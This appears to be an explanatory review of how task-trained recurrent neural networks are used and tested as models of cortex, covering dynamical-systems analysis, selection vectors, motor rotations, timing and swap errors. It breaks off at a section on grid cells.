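# Task-trained recurrent networks as models of cortex: how their mechanisms were tested, and what this implies for explaining AI systems

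## What a task-trained recurrent network is and how it becomes a claim about cortex

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its state depends on its earlier states as well as its current input. Since about 2013, neuroscientists have trained RNNs on the tasks they give to monkeys and rats, worked out how the trained networks solve them, and proposed that the animals' cortex solves them the same way. These networks are called task-trained because an algorithm adjusts their connection weights until they perform the task, without using brain recordings.

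In an influential early study, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues recorded neural activity in monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue. They also trained an RNN on an analogous task and used it to propose a candidate mechanism for prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour. A mechanism here is an account of how inputs, internal dynamics and readout together produce the behaviour, precise enough to predict what an intervention would do.

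### From electrodes to state space

An extracellular electrode picks up voltage fluctuations from the neurons near its tip. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the usual processing. Software filters out the slow part of the signal, marks threshold crossings as candidate spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire), and sorts the spikes by waveform into groups that probably come from one neuron each. Smoothing the spike train gives a firing rate. Researchers often also analyse the unsorted signal, called "multi-unit" activity, which combines several neighbouring neurons.

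Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single units and 1,014 multi-units from two monkeys. Because they recorded most of the units in separate sessions, they built a composite population by averaging each unit's firing rate over trials of the same type and combining the averages as if all the units had been active together. Current probes can record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so many experiments no longer need a composite.

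For a long time, researchers usually analysed neurons one at a time, plotting each cell's firing rate against some feature of the stimulus or the movement. The resulting curve was often easy to interpret in sensory areas, but usually not in prefrontal cortex. In the monkey recordings, a single unit's firing rate could vary with the coming choice, the context, the strength of the motion and the strength of the colour. The units didn't fall into distinct types either. They formed a continuum that included nearly every combination of these variables, with units that followed only one variable at one end. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It undermines explanations in which a colour cell excites a choice cell, because few cells vary with colour alone or choice alone.

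The solution was to study the population as a whole. State space has one axis per neuron, so the population's activity at one moment is a point, and its change over time traces a trajectory. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. Plotting one against the other shows where the pendulum will go from any starting point. A cortical population's state space has hundreds of axes instead of two, but researchers can look for meaningful directions in it, such as the choice axis, along which activity predicts the animal's coming choice. Even when every neuron mixes several signals, those signals can lie along separate directions in state space.

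Still, a trajectory shows only how the activity changed over time. Many different circuits could have produced the same trajectory, and the recordings rarely include the connections between neurons.

### Why researchers train networks instead of building them

Theorists had long modelled cortical circuits by hand, choosing a mechanism, building a network that used it, and checking whether the network behaved like the animal. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give three reasons for training networks instead. First, some behaviours are too complex to model by hand. Second, hand-built models are simple by design, so they tend to miss the variety of responses that prefrontal neurons show. Third, training may help explain why a brain works as it does. If training on some objective, under some constraints, yields a network that looks like the brain, then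 the brain may have evolved under similar pressures.

For Mante and colleagues, the appeal of training a network was that they could specify what it should do while leaving how to do it almost entirely open. The solution is informative because nobody built it in, but leaving it open also means that the procedure doesn't guarantee that an animal's brain arrived at the same one.

The equation for the network is short. In the notation of Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, with a time constant τ added, it reads:

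τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Jᵢₖ rₖ + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ,  where rᵢ = h(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, roughly the net input current to a neuron, and rᵢ is its firing rate. The function h turns activation into rate; a common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The weight of the connection from unit k to unit i is Jᵢₖ. The external input uₖ could be, for instance, the momentary evidence for rightward motion, and Bᵢₖ is its weight onto unit i. The term −xᵢ is a leak that makes a unit's activation decay toward zero over a time of about τ when the unit receives no input. The output z is a weighted sum of the rates, Σₖ wₖ rₖ, plus a constant, and its sign can represent the choice.

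Some authors write the equation for the rates instead of the activations, and many add noise. The basic design has hardly changed in over a decade. For example, *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) uses 64 tanh units with a τ of 100 milliseconds. The basic form doesn't represent individual spikes or separate cell types, although some researchers add such constraints.

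Training begins with random weights. The researcher defines a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, such as the mean squared difference. For a dot-motion task, the correct output can be the sign of the average evidence, +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the weight, L the loss and η the step size. For a recurrent network, the algorithm computes the gradient by treating each time step as a further layer and passing the error backwards through all of them, a method called backpropagation through time.

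Training is long by an animal's standards. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained each network on 120,000 batches of 256 trials, or about 31 million trials, whereas their rats averaged 542 trials a session. Yang and Wang write that neuroscientists consider exact backpropagation biologically unrealistic, because updating each connection would require precise information about weights elsewhere in the network. The proposals about cortex therefore concern the finished solution, not how the animal learned it.

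### How to find out what a trained network does

We can see every weight in a trained network without understanding how the network performs its task. Much of the field adopted Sussillo and Barak's method for working this out, which draws on dynamical systems theory. F(x) denotes the right-hand side of the equation, which gives the speed and direction in which the state x is moving.

The analysis starts with a search for fixed points, the states at which the activity stops changing while the input stays constant. Sussillo and Barak defined q(x) = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the rate of change of the network's state x, so q is zero exactly at the fixed points. They minimised q numerically from many starting states that the network passes through during the task. This search finds both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. Running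 the network until it settles would find only the stable ones. The fixed points depend on the constant input, so a cue that signals a change of context can replace one set with another.

The next step is to linearise the network around a fixed point x*. Very close to x*, a small displacement δx obeys dδx/dt ≈ M δx, where M is the Jacobian, the matrix describing how each unit's rate of change responds to a small change in each unit. For this network, its entries are Jᵢⱼ h′(xⱼ), with 1 subtracted along the diagonal, where h′ is the slope of h at the fixed point. Linear systems of this kind can be solved completely.

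The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M determine how a displacement changes over time. A displacement along an eigenvector with real eigenvalue λ keeps its direction, and its size changes in proportion to exp(λt). It decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and persists if λ is near zero, as a memory requires. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation.

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input lines, giving eight possible memories. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between pairs of memories. They predicted that the network used these saddles to switch between memories,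 and tested this with input pulses of gradually increasing size. As the pulses grew, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to carry it across to the next memory.

A network can work without exact fixed points. Another network, with 100 units, had to hold two continuous values at once so that it could report the average of the last two pulses it received. It formed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter much during a trial. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds to make the drift visible, whereas a normal operation took about 30 seconds. They then replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each slow point, and compared the two. With inputs that ranged from −1 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new value and 0.074 for shifting the previous value along.

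Linear approximations are local, and Vyas and colleagues warn that they can fail for trajectories that run far from any fixed point. Sometimes they work surprisingly well even there, so researchers need to check them in each network. In a network that Sussillo and Barak trained to generate sine waves, the linearised dynamics around a point in the middle of each loop gave the right frequency for all 51 waves. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open how far the method would generalise.

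### Line attractors and the selection vector

Making decisions from noisy evidence requires a running total that holds its value when the evidence pauses, so every value along some line must be a stable state. A row of neighbouring stable states is called a line attractor. In the linearised system, one eigenvalue is near zero and all the others are negative. The eigenvector for the near-zero eigenvalue points along the line.

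The choice axis and the line attractor are easy to confuse. Researchers estimate the choice axis from activity by finding the direction that predicts the decision. A line attractor is a property of the dynamics, in which a state pushed off the line returns to it, while a state pushed along the line stays at its new position. It is a long-standing hypothesis that cortex has a line attractor lying along its choice axis.

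The effect of a piece of evidence on the total depends on both the direction in which it first pushes the state and how the recurrent connections then carry the state back to the line. The state may return to a different point from where it started. If a brief input displaces the state by a vector i, the final shift along the line is the dot product s · i, where s is called the selection vector. This vector is the left eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue, while the line itself follows the right eigenvector.

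Two variables are enough to see this. Let x₁ be the choice and let x₂ receive the input:

dx₁/dt = a·x₂  
dx₂/dt = −x₂

If x₂ is zero, the state does not change, whatever the value of x₁, so every point (x₁, 0) is a fixed point and the x₁ axis is a line attractor. The matrix M has rows (0, a) and (0, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −1. The right eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, 0), which points along the line.

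The selection vector can be found from a combination of the two variables that never changes. The rate of change of x₁ + a·x₂ is a·x₂ − a·x₂ = 0, so that combination is conserved, and the selection vector is (1, a). If the state starts at (0, 0), a unit pulse into x₂ moves it to (0, 1). From there x₂ decays as exp(−t) while x₁ rises as a(1 − exp(−t)). With a = 2, x₂ has fallen to 0.37 and x₁ has reached 1.26 after one unit of time. Eventually x₂ approaches 0 and x₁ approaches 2. The dot product of the selection vector and the pulse gives the same final value directly, (1, 2) · (0, 1) = 2. In general, the pulse moves the choice by a.

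That pulse was perpendicular to the line attractor, with no effect on x₁ at the instant it arrived, and yet it moved the choice by 2. The reverse can happen as well. With a still at 2, a pulse of (−2, 1) shifts x₁ by −2 immediately, but (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0, and the relaxation brings the choice all the way back to where it began. Mante and colleagues found this behaviour in their trained network. A given input pulse pushed the state a similar distance along the line in both contexts, and the relaxation then amplified the push when the input was relevant and undid it when it was not. The cue had turned the selection vector, which amounts to changing a in the example. (Pagan and colleagues later showed that this is one of three ways to make an input count in one context only.)

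### Three claims of increasing strength

Papers in this field can move from a trained network to a statement about the brain within a page, making three different claims along the way.

The weakest claim is that the network performs like the animal. Training mostly ensures this, at least for overall accuracy, so the claim rules out few candidates. It is still not trivial, because animals make characteristic mistakes that an optimised network may not make. *Setting up for failure* (2025) used a visual working memory task in which people and animals are prone to swap errors, where they report an item they saw but were not asked about. Networks trained on the full distribution of responses, including mistakes, reproduced the pattern of responses, while networks trained to do the task as well as possible did not.

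A stronger claim is that the network's activity resembles the recordings, since two networks that make identical choices can have quite different activity. The resemblance is also some evidence for the model, because the network was not trained to produce it and might not have done so. The network of Mante and colleagues matched four main features of the monkeys' neural trajectories but missed another. The colour and motion signals faded before the stimulus ended in the monkeys but persisted in the network.

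That weight depends on how the model was built. Vyas and colleagues distinguish task-based modelling from data modelling, in which researchers adjust a network's parameters to reproduce recorded activity. Because a data-fitted model is built to match the recordings, a good match is much less surprising, and the model needs to be tested on something not used in the fit. Its advantage is that it is constrained by a particular animal's neurons and not just by a task description. The networks in *Setting up for failure* fall between the two types because they were fitted to subjects' behaviour but not to their neural activity.

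It also depends on what "resembles" means. Most comparisons concern representational geometry, the arrangement of activity patterns relative to one another. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), for example, scores how well weighted sums of one system's activity can track weighted sums of the other's. Fixed-point topology is a different property. It describes which fixed points exist, whether each is stable, and which lead to which, regardless of their exact positions. Two networks can share one property and differ in the other. A straight line attractor and a sharply curved one have the same topology but different geometry. A network with a single resting state can trace much the same line as a line attractor while an input drives it outward, but when the input stops, it returns to its resting state, whereas a network with a line attractor stays where it is. Neither property determines the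 selection vector. In the two-variable example, the fixed points are the same for a = 2 and a = 0, but the pulse has no effect on the choice when a = 0.

The strongest claim is that the network's mechanism is the brain's. Anyone who makes it must also predict what would happen in conditions that nobody has recorded yet, including interventions. Suppose a second system has no x₂, and its pulse goes straight into x₁ with size 2. It ends up in the same place as the first system and so makes the same choices, and the settled activity along the choice axis is not enough to tell the two apart. But if x₂ is held at zero, the pulse loses its effect in the first system, while the second behaves as before.

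To infer from this resemblance that the network and cortex share a mechanism, one must also assume that few mechanisms could produce both the behaviour and the recorded activity. Training a single network cannot establish this, because it yields only one solution. Pagan and colleagues engineered networks with deliberately different mechanisms for a task like the monkeys', and the choices and averaged trajectories of all of them qualitatively resembled the animal data.

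The literature doesn't always distinguish these claims. Mante and colleagues were fairly careful, writing that their network "suggests" a mechanism. Bayones and colleagues likewise treat task-trained networks as a way to generate and test hypotheses, but they judge a model mainly by whether it reproduces both behaviour and the geometry, timescales and task-dependent transformations of the recorded population. A network could meet that criterion and still respond to an intervention differently from the brain.

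## Networks trained on a task and then compared with recordings

Most tests of a task-trained network compare its activity with recordings from an animal performing the same task. If researchers have already seen the recordings, they can adjust the network, or the way they compare it, until the two agree. Predicting activity in a condition nobody has examined yet is a stronger test, because the prediction could well be wrong. Most of the best-known matches in this literature are to recordings that already existed.

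### Colour and motion in prefrontal cortex

Mante and colleagues recorded from their monkeys to test the idea that attention works by weakening irrelevant signals in sensory areas, before they reach prefrontal cortex. If so, little information about the dots' colour should reach prefrontal cortex while a monkey is judging their motion.

The two macaques, A and F, watched each cloud of dots for three-quarters of a second. The shape and colour of the point they were looking at indicated whether to judge the dots' colour or their motion. After a delay, they answered with a quick eye movement to one of two targets. The strength and direction of both signals varied at random, so colour and motion could indicate different targets. The animals did well, though the irrelevant feature slightly influenced their choices. The electrodes were in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex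 that helps select and trigger eye movements.

Mante and colleagues analysed the joint activity of some 1,400 units by first finding the 12 directions in state space along which average activity varied most. Within the space spanned by those directions, they used regression to define four perpendicular axes, for choice, motion, colour and context. The resulting trajectories were reliable, with those from one random half of the trials explaining 94% of the variance in those from the other half.

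While the dots were on, the activity moved steadily along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices, as expected if the population is adding up evidence. The evidence also pushed the activity sideways, along the motion or colour axis, and stronger evidence pushed it further. The axes pointed in roughly the same directions in both contexts, and irrelevant signals pushed the activity sideways by a comparable amount to relevant ones. The cue also shifted all the trajectories along the context axis, so the two contexts occupied different parts of state space.

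Mante and colleagues used these four properties to argue against three models. In the early-selection model, a filter removes the irrelevant input before it reaches prefrontal cortex, and the relevant input pushes the activity straight along the choice axis. But the recorded trajectories were curved, and the irrelevant input did reach prefrontal cortex. In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion pushed the activity further along the motion axis than medium-strength relevant motion did. Yet the strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the weaker relevant motion had a large effect.

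Another model lets both inputs in but changes their directions with context, so that each input lines up with the choice axis only when it is relevant. The remaining model keeps the input directions fixed and rotates the choice axis instead. Under either model, the axes would have differed between contexts, but the measured axes hardly differed.

This evidence is limited in two ways. First, irrelevant signals were somewhat weaker than relevant ones, so the case against filtering depends on judging that the reduction was too small to explain the behaviour. Later reanalyses of the same recordings have reopened that question. Second, monkey F's motion signal behaved like monkey A's, but its colour signal did not. Across monkey F's units, sensitivity to colour and sensitivity to choice had a correlation of 0.85, so colour evidence produced nearly the same pattern of activity as a choice. The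 early-selection model predicts this for a relevant input, but it does not predict the weak colour signal that also appeared along a separate axis in both contexts. Mante and colleagues concluded that they could neither accept nor reject early selection with confidence for colour in monkey F, so their case covers motion in both monkeys but colour only in monkey A.

The researchers needed a mechanism that would let the same input move activity along a fixed choice axis in one context but not in the other, and they looked for one in a trained network. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs and a context signal. It developed two line attractors, one for each context, and each ended in two stable states that corresponded to the two choices. Only one line existed at a time, and the context signal determined which. In each context, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant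 input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one at every point along the line.

The network had all four properties of the recordings, though its design guaranteed part of the match. The context signal could not weaken the sensory inputs before they entered the network, so the inputs had to be equally strong in both contexts. Mante and colleagues also set the noise level so that the network's accuracy roughly matched the monkeys'. The line attractors and the selection vector, however, came from training.

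The match was also qualitative. Mante and colleagues found the same features in both systems but did not measure how closely the network's trajectories followed the monkeys'. There was one marked mismatch, which was that sensory signals faded in the monkeys but not in the network. Mante and colleagues suggested that inputs to prefrontal cortex weaken once the animal has decided. This may be right, but the network did not include any such weakening.

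This network resembled data that had already been collected. It also produced a new hypothesis, a rotating selection vector, which the recordings alone were unlikely to suggest. But Mante and colleagues computed that vector from the network's connection weights, and they had no such weights for the monkeys. About a decade later, a version of the task for rats allowed a sharper test of the mechanism.

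The network's solution might be an artefact of backpropagation, which brains probably don't use. Miconi (2017), in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, trained networks on the same task with a more realistic rule. Each connection keeps a running tally, e, of how its input coincides with fluctuations in the receiving neuron. At the end of the trial the network gets a single reward R, and the weight changes by η·e·(R − R̄), where R̄ is the expected reward and η is the learning rate. These networks also integrated the relevant input selectively, and their activity resembled the monkey recordings. This eases the concern about backpropagation, although it's another match to the same data and not a new test.

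### Reaching and the pressure towards simple dynamics

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether neurons in motor cortex represent features of a movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand, or drive the muscles more directly. Vyas and colleagues describe a third approach, studying how the activity at one moment produces the activity at the next. On this view, the activity before a reach sets a starting state, and the system's dynamics then carry the state along a path that generates the movement.

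Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, asked what such dynamics would look like in a network that had to produce real muscle activity. Two monkeys made 27 kinds of reach, some curving around barriers. The researchers recorded from primary motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex, with 161 units in one monkey and 307 in the other. They also recorded the electrical activity of the main upper-arm muscles, then trained networks of 300 units to output that activity.

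The network received deliberately simple inputs, with six steady values indicating which reach to prepare and another signal to hold still. Once these inputs switched off, the network had to generate the muscle patterns through its recurrent connections.

Sussillo and colleagues trained two kinds of network. For the "complicated" kind, the only goal was to match the muscles. For the "regularised" kind, the loss had three extra terms:

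loss = muscle error + α·R_L2 + β·R_FR + γ·R_J

R_L2 penalised large input and output weights, and R_FR penalised high firing rates. R_J, which was new, penalised the recurrent part of the Jacobian. If that part were zero, every disturbance would decay within about the time constant τ, so the penalty removes any dynamics that the network doesn't need for its output. The constants α, β and γ set the strength of each penalty.

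Both kinds reproduced the muscle activity equally well, but they did it differently inside. To compare them with the recordings, Sussillo and colleagues used a method called jPCA, which fits the population's activity with a linear system that can only rotate. The fit, R², is the share of the activity's moment-to-moment change that rotation accounts for. For monkey J the results were:

| | Recordings | Regularised network | Complicated network |
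|---|---|---|---|
| Error in muscle activity | – | 7% | 7% |
| Fit of purely rotational dynamics (R²) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |

Canonical correlation analysis gave a similar ranking. Averaged over the ten best-matching patterns, the correlation with the recordings was 0.74 for the regularised network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for the alternatives, which included the complicated network, two models whose units followed the movement of the hand, and an untrained network. The untrained network's score is a warning that two sets of activity that both change when the movement starts will correlate to some extent, whatever produces them.

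When the hold signal turned off, the regularised network's dynamics had a single fixed point. Activity rotated around it in the same direction for every reach, and only the size and starting phase of the rotation differed. The output weights combined a few rotations of different frequencies into the muscle patterns, much as a few sine waves can add up to a complicated wave. The complicated network had a very large number of approximate fixed points and no comparably simple description.

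A network that Sussillo and colleagues trained without penalties on complex dynamics produced the right muscle activity, but it resembled the recordings from motor cortex only slightly more than an untrained network did. They also followed networks trained with the penalties. The error in muscle activity fell quickly and then stayed almost flat, even rising slightly, while the penalties kept simplifying the dynamics and the resemblance to the recordings kept increasing. The researchers suggest that cortex may use simple dynamics because these are robust. The networks trained with penalties tolerated noisy inputs and damaged connections much better than the more complicated networks did.

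The regularised network was closer to the neural recordings than the muscle activity was, and the muscles showed neither the rotations nor the activity before the movement. These findings count against the explanation that the network resembles motor cortex only because both resemble the muscles.

The networks depended partly on the recordings, however. Sussillo and colleagues derived the six preparatory inputs from the monkeys' neural activity, and their correlation analysis began 400 milliseconds before the movement, when some of that preparation was still under way. This can't explain why the regularised network did better, since the complicated one received inputs derived in the same way. They also set the strength of the penalties by hand, and they stopped reducing the muscle error when further training no longer brought the networks closer to the neural data. Members of the same group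 had already reported the rotations in 2012. This result was therefore another match to existing data, though the failed networks make it more informative than a single success would have been.

### Predicting activity at different cycling speeds

*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (Saxena, Russo and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a real prediction. Two monkeys turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards, and the researchers sorted the speeds into eight bins, from about 0.8 to 2.1 turns a second. Without using any neural recordings, they trained 100 networks, 25 for each combination of monkey and direction, to produce the recorded muscle activity. Each network received a constant input whose level set the speed, and 96 of the networks learned the task.

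The muscle activity traced a different and often kinked path at each speed. In all 96 networks, however, the activity in the directions of greatest variance followed a rough ellipse at each speed, and the ellipses for different speeds lay stacked next to one another. Each ellipse was a stable cycle, meaning that the activity returned to it after Saxena and colleagues pushed it away. The activity along the ellipse maintained the rhythm, and smaller signals in other directions of state space gave the muscle patterns their detailed shape.

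The reason for this arrangement has to do with what they call tangling. In a system that runs on its own dynamics, the current state determines what happens next. It is therefore risky to pass through nearly the same state at two moments that call for different continuations, because a little noise could send the activity down the wrong path. They measured the risk at time t as

Q(t) = max over t′ of |ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + ε)

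where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Q is large when two similar states are moving in very different directions. An ellipse keeps Q low within one speed. Running around the same ellipse faster would raise it, because the same states would then need different rates of change, and moving the ellipse to a new place for each speed avoids the problem.

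The networks therefore predicted that motor cortex activity would trace an ellipse at every speed, and that the ellipses would be far enough apart to keep tangling low, even where muscle activity was highly tangled. Recordings from 49 neurons in one monkey and 52 in the other matched these predictions. Neural trajectories were more elliptical than muscle trajectories in every condition, and their tangling stayed low within and across speeds.

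The evidence for the stacking is weaker on its own than the evidence on tangling. In one monkey, the stacking was visible in the three directions of greatest variance. In the other, Saxena and colleagues had to search for the direction that best predicted cycling speed, which would tend to put the speeds in order anyway. The direction separating the speeds held 4 to 5% of the variance in each animal. Measuring tangling doesn't require choosing such a direction, and tangling rose when they artificially removed the separation between speeds from the neural data.

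They also compared how well the main patterns in each network and the main patterns in the muscles accounted for individual neurons' activity. The network patterns did significantly better for 90 of the 96 networks, but their advantage varied widely. In one monkey, the gain in R² was 0.41 to 0.55 for forward cycling and 0.03 to 0.12 for backward cycling.

The networks' activity could have failed to match the neural activity, since nobody had fitted them to it. But training them required muscle recordings from the same task, so the match wasn't predicted before the experiment began. The result also depended on an assumption about the input. When each speed had its own unrelated input, the networks never produced the stack, and when the input was a rhythm to follow, only some of them did. Saxena and colleagues argue that a graded input is the natural choice if the brain adjusts speed continuously.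 That's plausible, but little is known about what signal motor cortex receives during cycling. They also mention a study of locomotion at different speeds in which the separation between the trajectories accounted for less than 1% of the variance, probably too little to prevent tangling.

Networks with the same stacked ellipses could produce different outputs and differ in the stability of their dynamics, so the paper interprets the stack as a common scaffold and not as evidence for one specific computation.

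### Rotations from sensory feedback

Many researchers took the rotations in motor cortex as a sign that its own recurrent connections generate the movement, largely without help from the senses. The network of Sussillo and colleagues supported this reading because it had no sensory feedback at all. (They said themselves that it was a model of the dynamics and not of where in the nervous system the dynamics come from.)

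Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds. One task was to bring the arm back after a sudden push, and the other was to reach for a target. The researchers also trained a second version with no recurrent connections between its units, so that any change over time after the start of the movement had to come from the feedback.

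The network without recurrent connections still showed rotational dynamics. In the reaching task, purely rotational dynamics fit its activity with an R² of 0.46, compared with 0.70 for the recurrent network. In the push task, the values were 0.43 and 0.55. All four values were significantly higher than those for artificial data with the same basic statistics.

The rotation could come from joint angle and joint velocity. As a limb moves and comes to rest, its velocity rises and falls while the angle changes, so a plot of one against the other traces an arc. Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations in these signals in both the simulated arm and the monkeys. When they had the networks track a target moving at constant speed, the rotations became weaker.

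The recordings also suggest that rotations are not a special signature of a pattern generator in motor cortex, because they were just as clear in areas that receive signals from the limb. In monkeys resisting a push, the rotational fit was 0.41 in motor cortex and 0.49 in somatosensory and parietal cortex, areas that process touch and the position of the body. During reaching, it averaged 0.51 in a somatosensory area of two monkeys.

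In a commentary on this work, *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, Sani and Shanechi (2021) concluded that rotations in motor cortex may depend on feedback from the moving arm. Another candidate explanation comes from a 2024 paper, *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, which attributes the rotations to waves of activity that travel across the cortex.

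Timing is a good argument for internal dynamics. Sussillo and colleagues point out that motor cortex becomes active about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves and that feedback takes at least another 25 milliseconds to arrive, so for nearly 200 milliseconds the activity can't be a response to the movement. Saxena and colleagues add that somatosensory activity is fairly tangled during cycling, so feedback alone would not obviously produce the smooth trajectories seen in motor cortex. Networks they trained with delayed feedback also kept the stacked ellipses unless the feedback was strong enough to dominate the network.

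These arguments make a purely feedback-driven motor cortex unlikely, but the dynamics may not arise in motor cortex alone, because early activity could also depend on loops through the thalamus or other cortical areas. Saxena and colleagues accept this and expect the real dynamics to combine several such loops with feedback from the body. The dispute has therefore narrowed to how much each loop contributes. A rotation score can't settle that, because very different circuits produce similar scores. Interrupting a particular loop would be a better test.

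### Timing an interval

Researchers have also used networks to form hypotheses about how animals time an action without an external clock. A 2025 review, *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, describes the main possibilities. Neurons' activity might rise steadily and trigger the action when it reaches a threshold. Or each neuron's activity might follow its own nonlinear course, so that the combined pattern indicates how much time has passed. In a special case of this, the neurons are active one after another.

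Wang and colleagues (2018) recorded from the medial frontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to produce intervals of different lengths. According to *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits*, the firing profiles they found were complex, but stretched for long intervals and shrank for short ones. This effect, called temporal scaling, combines two of the older ideas, because a complex pattern marks the elapsed time but the whole pattern runs faster or slower, as a ramp would.

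Their recurrent network received a brief pulse that started each interval and a steady input that set the speed. Its units showed the same stretching and shrinking. A steady input can't directly multiply the speed of a recurrent network, so, as Saxena and colleagues explain, it has to move the activity to a different region of state space, where the dynamics are faster or slower. This is possible in the standard equation because the S-shaped function h is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. An input that pushes units towards a flat end weakens their influence on one another.

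Wang and colleagues chose the steady input partly because the thalamus appeared to play that role in their data. The recordings had therefore influenced the network's design before the two were found to match. The network did show that a steady signal is enough to produce the scaling.

Remington and colleagues (2018) used a more flexible version of the task, in which monkeys measured an interval and then produced either the same interval or one 1.5 times as long, depending on the context. In the frontal cortex, the measured interval appeared to set the starting state, while the context acted like a steady input that moved the trajectories to another region. Both changed the speed at which the activity unfolded. Networks that received the context as a steady input organised their activity in a similar way. Saxena and colleagues noticed that their cycling trajectories were also arranged similarly,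 although the task and the brain area were different. This geometry may therefore come from the problem of controlling speed rather than from the particular circuit that solves it.

Sohn and colleagues (2019) studied how expectations affect timing. When people and monkeys reproduce an interval, their responses tend to be biased towards the average of the intervals they have met before, which is a sensible strategy when the measurement is noisy. In the monkeys' frontal cortex, activity followed a curved path over the range of expected intervals. Reading out time along a straight line through such a curve squeezes the extremes towards the middle, which produces the bias. Networks trained on the task had a similar curve. The researchers tested what the curvature did by intervening in the networks, which they could not do in the same way in the monkeys. The evidence about the brain is therefore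 again mainly a resemblance between the networks and the recordings.

One timing study, *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves* (Hardy, Goudar and colleagues, 2018), tested a prediction from its networks on new subjects. Hardy and colleagues trained the networks to produce the same pattern at different speeds. The networks reproduced the familiar finding that timing errors grow with the length of the interval. Their responses were also more precise, in absolute time, when the whole pattern ran faster. Hardy and colleagues then tested this less obvious prediction on people and confirmed it. Because the prediction concerned behaviour, the result supports the general idea of a population clock but doesn't show that any particular brain area works like the network.

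### Training on mistakes

All of these networks learned to produce correct outputs, or the muscle activity of successful movements. But if a mechanism never produces an animal's characteristic mistakes, the animal probably doesn't use it. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel) used such mistakes to narrow down the candidate mechanisms.

In their task, a subject sees two coloured items, waits, receives a cue that picks out one of them, waits again, and then reports its colour or, in a swap error, the other item's. Mean squared error is a poor training goal for this behaviour because it encourages responses that cluster around a single value, while the real responses form two clusters. The researchers instead used a method from diffusion models, which underlie many image generators. They took a response from the desired distribution, added noise in small steps, and trained the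 network to undo the noise step by step during the second delay. A network trained this way can produce responses in either cluster.

The method needs far more responses than an experiment can provide, so Radmard and colleagues generated them with a statistical model of swap errors. They tuned the model by hand to produce typical error patterns rather than fitting it to a particular data set. The networks therefore learned a realistic summary of how people and animals fail rather than any subject's actual responses.

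The brain recordings used for the comparison came from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two macaques and were published by Panichello and Buschman in 2021. The monkeys remembered one colour in the upper half of their view and one in the lower half, and swapped them on roughly 10% of trials. Before the cue, the activity representing the upper colour and the activity representing the lower colour lay in perpendicular planes of state space. During the cue the planes turned until they were parallel, and they stayed parallel until the monkey responded.

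Networks trained to make swap errors at about the monkeys' rate showed the full alignment, with the same sharp rise during the cue, while networks trained to be as accurate as possible did not. Networks trained with the diffusion method but without any swap errors also lacked the rapid rise, so the training method alone wasn't responsible. The difference appeared even though the analysis used only correct trials.

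In 2024, Alleman and colleagues analysed the monkey recordings and found evidence suggesting that swaps mostly arise when the animal selects an item from memory, not from storing the colours in the wrong places. The same analysis gave a similar result for the networks, which was another match between them and the recordings.

Radmard and colleagues also tried to produce swaps in an accurate network by adding noise or placing the two items closer together than in training. These changes made the network less precise but didn't produce swaps. Researchers often explain errors as the result of noise disturbing a good mechanism, but that explanation failed here.

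All the matches are to recordings that other groups had already published, and Radmard and colleagues can't yet fully explain why training on errors brings the networks closer to cortex. They proposed an experiment to test a new prediction from the networks but had not yet run it. In versions of the networks where the items could appear at any location and nearby items were easier to confuse, the two planes were already partly aligned before the cue when the items were close together. If monkeys work the same way, they should make more swap errors on trials when the planes are more aligned before the cue.

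## Grid cells: a match that depended on the training target

A researcher who trains a network to explain a known recording makes many choices, and one of them can by itself make the network match the recording. Grid cells are a well-studied example. Several groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their position developed units resembling the grid cells of rats. Critics then showed that the resemblance depended on the output the networks were trained to produce.

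### Grid cells and path integration

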